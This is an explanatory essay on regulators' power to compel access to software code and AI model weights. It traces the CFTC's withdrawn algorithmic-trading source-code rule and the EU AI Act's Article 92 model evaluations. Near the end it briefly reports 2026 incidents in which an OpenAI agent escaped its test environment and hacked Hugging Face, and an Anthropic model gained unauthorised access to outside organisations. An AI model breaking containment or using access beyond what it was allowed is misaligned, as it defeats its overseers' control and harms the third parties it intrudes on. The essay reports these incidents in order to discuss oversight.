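# What past fights over compelled source-code access teach about auditing AI models

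## Source code, model weights and the kinds of access an examiner can have

Compelled access is an inspection of a company's internal technology that the company cannot lawfully refuse. Over the past two decades, regulators, election officials and criminal defendants have sought it for several kinds of software, mostly because the software made decisions that mattered to people who could not see how it made them. The companies tended to resist, often by claiming that the software was a trade secret. AI models now raise the same dispute, with one large difference. Much of what an examiner wants to know about an ordinary program is in its code, but most of what they want to know about an AI model is outside its code.

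### Code and stored numbers

Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write to create a program. A program called a compiler translates it into what the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as machine-readable instructions for the computer's processor. Customers normally receive only the compiled version, which people can barely read, so examiners ask for the source code. Firmware is compiled software stored in a device such as an engine controller, together with the numbers the software uses.

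Those numbers are parameters: stored values that set how a program behaves without changing its code. Suppose a bank decides on small loans with this program:

```
limit = the number stored in the settings file
ratio = monthly debt payments / monthly income
if ratio is below limit: approve
otherwise: refuse
```

An applicant earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,050 of it on existing debts, so the debt-to-income ratio is 0.35. If the limit in the settings file is 0.40, the program approves the loan. If the bank lowers the limit to 0.30, the same program refuses the same applicant. An examiner who received only the source code from before and after the change would find the two versions identical.

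Even so, that examiner can learn from the code that the decision depends only on debt and income, and that a higher ratio never helps. Now suppose the bank rewrites the program so that it takes forty facts about the applicant, multiplies each by its own number, stored outside the code, adds up the results and approves any total above zero. A fact whose number is zero has no effect, and one with a large negative number can lead to a rejection. An examiner who reads only the code can no longer tell whether the applicant's age or postcode counts in their favour, or counts at all.

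This is true to a much greater degree of language models. In *microgpt* (February 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a very small language model. He writes that the file contains the whole algorithm and that everything else is efficiency. According to a university course page, *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), the model has 4,192 parameters and was trained on 32,033 first names. The page offers the parameters as a separate download.

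The program builds a name letter by letter. It turns the letters so far into lists of numbers, combines them with the stored parameters by multiplying and adding to get a score for every possible next letter, and draws one at random, favouring the high scores. Before training, the parameters are random numbers and the output is gibberish. During training, the program works through the list of names and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next letter more likely. After enough of this, the same 200 lines print plausible names, and they would print plausible medicine names if Karpathy had used a list of medicines instead.

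AI developers call these learned parameters model weights. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that has been in force since January 2026, defines a weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (text as reproduced by Counsel Stack). *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*, a programmer's guide to Karpathy's file, compares the file's 4,192 parameters with the hundreds of billions in a system like ChatGPT, which runs on the same core algorithm. Reading all the code that runs such a system would show an examiner how it computes an answer, but very little about whether it would help someone make a nerve agent.

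Access to the weights isn't enough either, because nobody can simply read them. The 0.40 in the loan program is a limit on debt, but no single number among the 4,192 in Karpathy's model has to stand for a rule such as "few names begin with X". The model's behaviour comes from all the numbers acting together, so an examiner who opens the file sees a long column of decimals and has to run the model and take measurements to learn anything from it.

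Source code can still be useful to an examiner. A 2024 report on openly released models by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists a model's architecture and training procedure among the other things that shape performance, and code records both. Companies also wrap their models in ordinary software, such as filters that block certain questions or answers, and an examiner can read that code as they would any other program's. A law can also define source code broadly. The definition in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, included configuration files and parameters.

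### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Black-box access lets an examiner only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. Anyone with a chatbot account has a version of this access. An examiner who has it for an AI model can run sets of test questions and search for prompts that produce harmful answers.

White-box access is the ability to inspect and run a system's internals. For an AI model, these are the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. With this access, an examiner can use the internals to guide the search for failures, study which internal activity contributes to an answer, and train the model a little further to find out whether it has a dangerous ability it doesn't normally show.

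Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a system was made and used, such as training data, documents and the developer's own test results. The term comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An examiner with this access can trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it, and aim new tests at weaknesses the developer already knows about.

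Source code, which most of the earlier fights were about, counts as outside-the-box information in this scheme and is now one supporting document among several. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The small language model above suggests that Google was partly right, since code alone reveals little about behaviour. But Google's example of a better way was input/output auditing, which is black-box access and so excludes the weights and training records as well as the code.

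An examiner can have white-box access without outside-the-box access. Someone with a complete set of weights but no documentation still has no reliable way to establish what the developer trained the model on. White-box work also doesn't require a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the examiner may run any process on the model but cannot take its parameters away. According to their comparison, this arrangement permits every white-box technique they list.

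The boundaries between these kinds of access are not sharp. Examiners may have something between black-box and white-box access, where they see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word or the intermediate reasoning it wrote before answering. Writers also classify the same item differently. Casper and colleagues treat further training of the model as part of white-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count the ability to do custom further training as outside-the-box access. Because a demand for "white-box access" could leave both sides arguing over what it includes, it is safer to list the items wanted.

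How much access an examiner needs depends on the question. According to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory results. The report also cites a group that wrote to the agency arguing that, to judge what a criminal could do with an advanced model, auditors need the access a thief would have after stealing the model's architecture and parameters.

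*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's internal teams may see everything. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that developers still decided how much access outside evaluators got, and often let them do no more than query the model. In the deeper pilots they knew of, developers had voluntarily added limited internal documents, the model's written-out reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and, in one instance, a staff interview.

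### Trade secrets, and disclosure to whom

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, which grants a fixed-term monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention, a trade secret is protected for as long as it stays secret. Source code and model weights can both qualify, and a company has good reason to worry about disclosing either, because a court cannot make a competitor forget what it has read.

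That worry applies fully to public disclosure, where anyone may read the material, copy it or work backwards from it. When material is disclosed confidentially to an authority, specific officials see it under a legal duty to keep it from everyone else, so it stays secret. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci complains that the EU's AI Act fails to distinguish between the two kinds of disclosure, and points to courts that do. In European competition cases, judges can set up a confidentiality ring, a closed group of people who may see sensitive evidence. American judges can similarly issue a protective order, which lets named people see secret material under set conditions.

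The duty on officials can be backed by penalties, as at the CFTC, where staff who leak a trade secret face fines, dismissal and prison. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US Supreme Court held that the criminal penalty for leaks was not a promise of confidentiality to the company. From 1972 to 1978, however, the pesticide law let companies mark data as trade secrets when they submitted it, and guaranteed confidentiality for what they marked. A company could reasonably rely on that explicit guarantee.

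Even confidential disclosure is risky, because every additional holder of a secret is another possible source of a leak. NTIA warns that outside access can endanger a developer's trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse of its system.

### Who can compel access, and what refusal costs

Some laws require all firms of a certain type to keep specified records and open them when the regulator asks, even if the regulator doesn't suspect wrongdoing. Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, for example, firms registered with the CFTC must keep their books and records open to inspection by any representative of the agency. A firm that refuses breaks the law, whatever the records contain. It can be fined and, in a serious case, lose the registration it needs to do business.

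An investigator who suspects a violation can send a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In practice, this differs from a routine inspection because the company can contest the demand before a judge without first handing over its code. It might argue that the demand is too broad or that the material is irrelevant to the case. In the United States, an agency generally cannot punish a company for ignoring its subpoena and has to ask a court to order compliance. A company that defies the court's order is in contempt, which can mean mounting fines or, for the people responsible, jail.

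Courts also order access under their own authority, when one side in a lawsuit or prosecution asks for evidence held by the other side or an outside company. The judge weighs the need for the material against the harm of revealing it. Refusing can again lead to contempt, and in a civil case the judge may also treat the disputed point as proved against a party that refuses. In a criminal case, if the maker of a forensic program refuses access to it, the judge may exclude the program's results, and the prosecution then loses that evidence because of an outside company's refusal.

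An authority that licenses or certifies products has a simpler option, which is to make access a condition of approval. A company can refuse if it is willing to stay out of the market. Pesticide makers face this choice when they register a product, and in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* the Supreme Court largely accepted the arrangement. The Court reasoned that a company that knows the conditions and hands over its data in exchange for the commercial benefits of registration can hardly claim that the government has taken its property.

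Four disputes tested these powers. In 2007 California's secretary of state required makers of the state's voting machines to submit their source code for independent review. In 2014 and 2015 the EPA and California's air regulator pressed Volkswagen to explain why its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) would have required firms that trade by algorithm to keep their source code and open it to inspection, but the CFTC (2020) withdrew the plan. In New Jersey, Corey Pickett, who was awaiting trial for murder, asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program whose analysis of mixed DNA linked him to the evidence. An appeals court ruled on his request in 2021.

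## Getting the legal power to demand code: the US algorithmic trading rule, 2015 to 2020

Between 2015 and 2020, the CFTC and the futures industry argued about the agency's legal power to demand the source code of trading algorithms, and mainly about whether it could do so without first giving a firm the chance to object. The dispute never got as far as an inspection. The CFTC could already get code by subpoena, and that was still its only settled route when the dispute ended.

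### The flash crash and the 2015 proposal

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. On May 6, 2010, the prices of share-index futures and many American shares plunged and recovered extremely fast. After studying this "flash crash", staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, concluded that when a market is already under stress, a program that sells a large block without regard to price can set off extreme price swings. In 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Rostin Behnam, who later became a commissioner, traced the rule to these two events in a statement published with the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

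Exchanges and regulators had written their older rules for people shouting in trading pits, including a requirement to record certain orders in non-erasable ink. The CFTC (2015) reported that over roughly the two years to October 2014, automated systems were on at least one side of over 60% of futures volume, and almost 80% in currency futures.

Only a small part of the December 2015 proposal concerned code. Most of it would have required trading firms, brokers and exchanges to screen orders automatically before they reached the market, and firms to test their algorithms. Under the code clause, each covered firm would have had to keep a "source code repository" with copies of all the code it used in live trading, and a record of who made each material change, when and why. Controversially, the firm would have held all this under the CFTC's general record-keeping rule, which would have required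 it to give access to any representative of the agency who asked.

The CFTC expected the rule to cover about 420 firms, but commenters thought its definitions would cover thousands. The agency received 54 letters, then 19 more after a public roundtable in June 2016, and many of them opposed the code clause. Some of the alarm came from commenters misreading the proposal as a plan to store every firm's algorithms centrally. One wondered whether a trader who built a formula in Excel would force Microsoft to disclose Excel's own code. The CFTC (2016) replied that it had never meant to collect code routinely. This did not resolve the main complaint, because a member of staff could still have required a firm to hand over its most valuable secret.

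Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the clause the most important provision in the proposal, because investigators without the code would have to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, disliked the word "repository" but accepted that firms should preserve their code and produce it when appropriate.

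### What the 2016 revision covered

On November 4, 2016, the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to publish a revised proposal (Futures Industry Association, or FIA, 2016). The proposal would have applied its requirements for algorithmic trading firms, including those about code, only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months or chose to be covered. The CFTC estimated that about 120 firms met this threshold, about 70 of which were already registered with it. Smaller firms' electronic orders would still have gone through automatic checks by a broker and an exchange.

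The revision also took code out of the general record-keeping rule. Staff would need a subpoena or a "special call" to obtain code, and the commissioners would have to approve either one. Surveillance staff had used special calls for years to get information from traders, without a vote of the commissioners each time. Under the revision, staff would use a subpoena to investigate a possible violation, and a special call to understand an unusual market event without having to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

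Firms would have to keep three kinds of record for five years: source code, records of changes to it, and log files of what the trading system did. The broad definition of source code included configuration files, parameters, and logic built into chips. Some firms put part of a trading algorithm into a programmable chip, so an examiner who asked only for software would miss it.

The CFTC added the log files because commenters had told it that code alone would not explain a trading incident. Suppose an algorithm that usually sells 100 contracts a minute suddenly sells 5,000. The code may show that it sells faster when trading volume rises, up to a limit held in a settings file. It doesn't show whether volume really rose that morning, whether a faulty data feed reported a false figure, or whether an employee had just raised the limit. A time-stamped log can show which of these happened, and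 participants at the roundtable made a similar point. But the revision required firms to keep only the logs and change records they produced in the ordinary course of business, so a firm that logged very little would have had few records to give the CFTC.

Some in the industry thought that even a full set of code would be nearly useless to a regulator. In FIA's *What's the big deal about source code?* (2016), Richard Gorelick, who sat on the executive committee of the association's group for trading firms, compared reading code to prevent market failures with taking a car apart to predict traffic. That is a fair objection to using code as an early warning, since a market crash can come from many algorithms reacting to each other. It is a weaker objection to the use Better Markets had in mind, which was finding out what happened after a failure, as investigators do when they take a car apart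 after a collision.

### Code that belongs to someone else

Many trading firms did not have the source code to hand over. They license their systems from software companies or exchanges, which supply the working program and keep the source code. The Commercial Alliance, a group of commercial energy and agricultural firms, told the CFTC that the vast majority of its members used other companies' code. Trading Technologies, a large supplier, said it gave customers no access to its source code. Another industry association warned that suppliers might stop serving regulated firms if the CFTC insisted on getting the code.

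Under the 2016 revision, a firm that could not meet a testing requirement solely because its system came from another company could get a certificate from the supplier stating that the supplier met it. The firm would then have to check that the certificate was accurate and get a new one after every material change. The CFTC did not expect firms to carry out detailed technical audits of their suppliers.

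A trading firm could not use a certificate to meet a demand for the code itself. If the commissioners issued a special call or subpoena to the firm for code held by its supplier, the firm had to make sure the supplier produced it. If the supplier refused, the firm was in breach. The drafters put this duty on a company that often had no means of carrying it out, and they kept it there after the industry explained the problem. Placing the duty on whoever held the code would have been more direct. A company that builds a product on another company's AI model over the internet has the same problem. It can produce its own instructions to the model and its records of the answers, but it does not have the model weights.

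### Giancarlo's dissent and the replies to it

J. Christopher Giancarlo, then the only Republican on the commission, cast the only vote against the revision. *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) contains a lot of lofty rhetoric about liberty and tyranny, but it also makes a fairly tight argument.

The CFTC could already obtain source code by subpoena. In the transcript of the CFTC's *Open Meeting of the Commission to Consider a Supplemental Proposal* (2016), Vince McGonagle, the director of the Division of Market Oversight, said that his division had never sought source code. The chairman, Timothy Massad, said that the enforcement division had done so several times, and that the agency issued subpoenas for enforcement but not for surveillance. McGonagle thought it an open question whether his division could already demand code under existing rules. So the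 agency could get code when it was investigating someone, but it was unclear whether it could do so when it only wanted to understand a market event.

Giancarlo thought the subpoena could serve both purposes. At the June roundtable, in *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he had pointed out that the courts let the CFTC subpoena anything "reasonably relevant" to an inquiry within its powers. A study of a market disruption could probably meet that low standard. The CFTC answered that it wanted to keep surveillance separate from investigations. That argument has some merit, because a firm that receives a subpoena will assume it is a suspect. But Giancarlo noted that nothing in the revision stopped oversight staff from giving their enforcement colleagues code they had obtained by special call. If they did so routinely, the separation would mean little, because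 enforcement lawyers would get the code without a subpoena.

Giancarlo also did not think that a special call would save time. Both routes required a majority vote of the commissioners, as McGonagle confirmed at the meeting, so a special call would be no quicker to issue than a subpoena. Giancarlo had already dismissed the idea that minutes might matter in a crisis, since nobody was going to read millions of lines of code while a market was falling. He was right about the time needed to issue the demand, but a firm that receives a subpoena can delay handing over its code by going to court. A special call gave the owner no chance to contest it, so it might well have been faster in a contested case.

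Giancarlo cared most about the owner's chance to challenge a demand in court. The owner of subpoenaed code can ask a judge to narrow the demand, change its timing, set conditions on how the agency handles the material, or protect anything covered by legal privilege. The 2016 text gave the recipient of a special call no equivalent. Giancarlo thought the commissioners' vote did not solve this problem, because it added a step for the government but gave the owner no say. *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (Crowell & Moring, 2016) adds that the text gave the commissioners no guidance on when to approve a special call.

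McGonagle replied that the CFTC would treat code like other trade secrets, such as traders' strategies, which staff could already see whenever they were relevant to an inquiry. He argued that the firm would lose nothing, since it could keep using its algorithm while the agency kept it secret. In *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal* (2016), the chairman argued that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines" and that examining human traders but not automated ones would favour machines. He said CFTC staff had for years reviewed the records of people who traded by hand, including sensitive facts about their stocks and purchase commitments, without a subpoena or a vote, and that code would get more protection than those records.

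This is a good argument for some kind of access, but the comparison fits log files better than code. A human trader's records show what the trader did and some of the reasons, but they don't contain a complete set of instructions that a rival could run. Giancarlo had made a similar distinction in June, when he said that code embodies future strategy while ordinary books and records describe past trades. Massad could have answered that purchase commitments also reveal future plans. Even so, a leaked algorithm would probably do more damage than a leaked stock report, so it is more reasonable for its owner to want a hearing first.

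Giancarlo also objected on security grounds. Hackers had stolen 21.5 million personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, including his own. The CFTC had made mistakes with confidential data too. A senator published the agency's confidential data on oil and gas traders in 2011, and the exchange operator CME alleged in 2012 that reports by CFTC economists had revealed individual customers' positions. Giancarlo wanted the rule to require staff to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and to return it afterwards.

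The revision mentioned some of these measures, but only in the explanatory text, as things the oversight division "could" specify. The binding part relied on existing secrecy law. When Giancarlo pressed McGonagle on this at the meeting, McGonagle said that further restrictions on how staff handled the code "certainly" made sense. It is hard to see why the CFTC did not write them into the rule. Penalties for leaks deter employees but do not keep out a foreign hacker, and secure reading rooms already existed.

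Giancarlo also feared that other regulators would copy the rule, starting with the SEC. American officials were opposing Chinese demands for the source code of US technology firms, and he thought the CFTC was undercutting their position. McGonagle answered that he was not an expert on global intellectual property and that the proposal fitted the agency's duty to keep its markets orderly.

### The constitutional objection

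Giancarlo called the lack of a right to object a denial of due process and warned that firms would challenge the rule in court. The closest precedent was a June 2015 US Supreme Court decision on a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotel operators to record information about guests, keep it for ninety days and show it to any police officer on demand. The Court struck down the inspection requirement 5 to 4 because operators had no opportunity for review before they had to comply, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*.

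The decision rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Under the general rule quoted by SCOTUSblog, the subject of an administrative search must be able to get review "before a neutral decisionmaker", unless there is consent, an emergency or something similar. The business must be able to challenge the demand before it is penalized for refusing. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel* points out that the Court did not change the duty to keep the records. Police could still see a register with the operator's consent or a proper warrant.

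The CFTC's first proposal looks a lot like the Los Angeles ordinance, because it opened code to any representative of the agency, much as the ordinance opened records to any police officer. The special call was more careful, but it probably did not fix the defect. Five commissioners, or three, may be more cautious than one staff member, but they are not neutral, because they belong to the agency that wants the code.

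The CFTC's best defence would have been an exception for closely regulated industries, which the government may inspect without prior review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. The Court refused to add hotels because they do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). The case for including futures trading is stronger, because Congress has long required registered firms to open their books and the flash crash is decent evidence of public risk. It is weaker for the 50 or so firms that the rule would have forced to register for the first time, since nobody had regulated them closely before.

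No court ruled on the objection because the rule never took effect. The objection was strong, though it might not have won, and the CFTC could have met most of it without giving up much. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) observes that Los Angeles only had to allow some possibility of review when a hotel objected, perhaps through something more like a subpoena. The CFTC could have done the same for trading firms by letting them take a special call to a judge or another neutral official. That would also have made the special call very similar to a subpoena, which was Giancarlo's point.

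### Why the rule failed

The commissioners had voted unanimously to publish the first proposal in November 2015, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the code clause, because Giancarlo explained that he normally voted to put proposals out for comment even when he had serious doubts about them. The clause was also not the reason the second vote passed in 2016. Bowen, who joined Massad in that vote, singled out the trading threshold and the two layers of risk controls in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Sharon Y. Bowen* (2016), and did not mention source code.

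Neither of them got to make the decision, because they voted four days before the presidential election. The commissioners had agreed to extend the comment period from 30 days to 60, so it was due to close on January 24, 2017, just after the new president took office. The trade newsletter The Risk Desk (2016) speculated that the next chairman might make it a mission to "fix" the rule, particularly if it was Giancarlo, who did become acting chairman in January.

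The revised proposal drew 27 letters. The CFTC's later summary lists complaints about detailed requirements, overlapping controls and costs that outweighed the benefits. It does not mention code, but the industry was still raising the subject in May 2017, when FIA (2017) objected to "random inspection" of source code. That phrase fitted the 2015 text much better than the revised procedure, which required a vote of the commissioners. The same letter argued that exchanges and firms had already adopted sensible controls on their own and that the whole rule was unnecessary.

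The CFTC formally withdrew the rule in the summer of 2020 by a vote of 3 to 2. None of the three commissioners who had voted in 2016 was still there. In its notice, the new commission rejected registering more firms, compelling code without a subpoena, and prescribing risk controls in detail. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, called the code requirement the most problematic. Brian Quintenz, who voted with him, called it a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. But both also wanted a different kind of regulation, in which the CFTC sets broad aims and exchanges choose how to meet them. The commission proposed three short principles along those lines at the same time. Dropping the code clause in 2017 would therefore probably not have saved the rest of the rule.

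The two dissenters did not try to keep the code clause either. Behnam agreed that market participants had raised valid concerns, but said that disliking one or a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when message traffic in one interest-rate futures market reportedly rose tenfold, and argued that mandatory controls could have prevented it. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the old rule "may have been a bridge too far". He supported publishing the new principles and opposed only the withdrawal of the old rule.

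The change of commissioners is therefore the best explanation for the end of the rule as a whole. But by 2020, even the commissioners who wanted to keep working on the rule were not defending the code clause. Several other arguments against the clause were never tested. Because the CFTC never obtained any code by special call, nobody learned whether hackers would have stolen it from the agency, or whether the agency's staff could have understood it, which commenters had also doubted.

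Giancarlo had said in 2016 that Congress, not an unelected agency, should decide whether the government may take code without a legal proceeding. Even someone who wants the government to have that power has a practical reason to agree, because three commissioners were enough to abandon it here and legislation is harder to undo. The European Union put its powers over AI models into legislation.

In its 2020 notice, the CFTC said it would not pursue proposals to make firms divulge source code without a subpoena. This is a statement of policy, and a later commission could make a new proposal. The withdrawal also removed the explicit duty to preserve code, change records and logs for five years, which had attracted much less opposition. Even the hedge funds' association had accepted a duty to preserve code and the records of changes to it. A subpoena can only reach code that still exists, so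 a firm that has overwritten the version it was running on the day of a crash cannot produce it.

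## What the law now lets governments demand from AI developers

The European Union has a stronger version of the power that the CFTC failed to give itself. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make providers of general-purpose AI models give examiners access to their models, and to fine providers that refuse. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks. The United States still relies mainly on voluntary testing and state laws that make developers publish documents about their safety work.

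### How an evaluation under Article 92 works

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would normally start by demanding documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these don't show whether the provider is obeying the Act, the Office can evaluate the model, according to the current text on the Commission's *Article 92* page.

The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", even if it doesn't suspect the provider of breaking the law. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert, but the Office can act without one. It must always consult a board of representatives from the member states, but the board has no veto.

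Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, but it is not required to.

The request for access has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, also requires the decision to specify which components the provider must open, by what technical means and on what conditions. The decision can also set minimum speeds, which matter because a test of 100,000 questions would take almost ten weeks if the provider's connection returned one answer a minute.

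Article 92 itself mentions access through APIs, the connections by which one program uses another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation gives this a broad meaning that includes source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the running model's internal state. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the text doesn't limit it to that. Together with the documents available under Article 91, this covers nearly everything that Casper and colleagues class as white-box or outside-the-box access.

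A provider might argue that the regulation goes too far, because the Act names source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation may only fill in the Act's details. The argument would probably fail, since "further appropriate technical means" is broad and an evaluation limited to code would reveal little about a model. The regulation also requires access to suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify accessing the weights to check whether a provider had published a copyright policy.

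Providers must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. These probably include safety filters, because an examiner testing whether a model can help design a nerve agent learns little if a separate filter blocks every question on the subject.

### Logging, outside experts and objections

The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Presumably, this is to stop the provider from training its model on the test questions or seeing which weaknesses the examiners have noticed. But companies also use logs to detect someone copying their models' weights. With logging off, neither side could easily establish afterwards whether a leak came from the evaluation. The regulation doesn't require a substitute, such as a log that a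 third party keeps sealed unless something goes wrong.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must usually choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous twelve months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must check that they have, or can use, adequate security procedures.

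These are factors for the Commission to consider, and a past contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. That flexibility is probably necessary because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

A provider can object in writing to an expert, and can ask for a later deadline if it gives reasons. The regulation sets out no procedure for contesting the demand for access itself before the deadline. The formal hearing comes much later, when the Commission plans to impose a fine. The Commission must then send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the Commission's file only at that stage. Only the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see other companies' secrets in the file, under terms of confidentiality.

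A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. A company that considers a demand for its weights excessive would therefore have to win a suspension quickly, or refuse and risk the fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that it applies to refusing access and giving misleading answers as well as breaking the Act's substantive rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusals. That appears to be a mix-up with Article 99, which sets those figures for misleading national authorities. Article 101, which governs general-purpose models, has a single maximum.

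For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its recall. In an urgent case, if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings for a fine.

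### Comparison with the American trading rule

The table sets these powers beside the CFTC's revised proposal of 2016, which came closer to becoming law than the looser version of 2015.

| | CFTC proposal, 2016 (withdrawn in 2020) | EU AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises access | A majority of the commissioners, for each subpoena or special call | The Commission, by a decision, after the AI Office consults the member states' board |
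| What is covered | Trading firms' source code, including parameters, plus change records and logs | Any part of a general-purpose model that the evaluation needs, including code, weights and hosting |
| When the company is heard | Subpoena: by a judge, before it hands over code. Special call: no provision | No set hearing before access; at least 21 days to reply in writing before a fine |
| What security is promised | Existing secrecy law; offline computers and similar measures only as suggestions | Binding duties of secrecy, adequate cybersecurity and deletion after use; no rule on where examiners work |

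The AI Act meets Giancarlo's demand that a legislature grant such a power, since an elected parliament and the member states' governments passed it. But the EU rules on a company's right to be heard look more like the special call he attacked than the subpoena he preferred, because the Commission decides what it needs and the provider has to sue if it disagrees.

The AI Act's security promises are better than the CFTC's because they are binding. Article 78 requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it adequately and delete it when they have finished, and the regulation extends these duties to outside experts. But "adequate" is a vague standard for files that a foreign intelligence service might try to steal. The regulation also doesn't specify whether the Commission may copy the weights or must examine them on the provider's machines. The Commission could settle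 this in each decision requiring access, which must state its conditions, and a provider would be right to press for that in advance.

The CFTC's proposal was better in one respect, because it would have required firms to keep old code for five years. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires a provider to keep the weights of a model it has replaced.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

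In the year before August 2026, the AI Office relied on cooperation, such as the technical compliance dialogues with providers described in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts OpenAI's offer of access to its new model with the pressure on Anthropic to let EU institutions examine its Mythos model. Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

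The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only months later (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). KIberblick reports that by September 10, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. None of these accounts describes a decision under Article 92, so the companies probably gave access voluntarily, though the prospect of compulsion may have helped persuade them.

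The first formal step was a set of information requests, which the AI Office sent on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. KIberblick reports more than 30 recipients. The requests covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers.

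Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office asked about every instance in which a model had broken containment, whether this affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, says the panel contributed questions.

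It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also notes. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this put the testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. Its argument is stronger when the company has already released the model that escaped. If the model has not been released, the exemption could prevent an evaluation when outsiders know least about the system.

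The Commission's November account describes information requests but no evaluation under Article 92. This order is normal, because insufficient written answers are one of the two grounds for an evaluation. It is also too early to draw conclusions from the lack of evaluations. Christoph draws a comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first case against a large platform within months but fined nobody in the first year. Many older models also aren't yet fully subject to the rules. WSGR Data Advisor notes that their providers generally have until August 2027 to comply.

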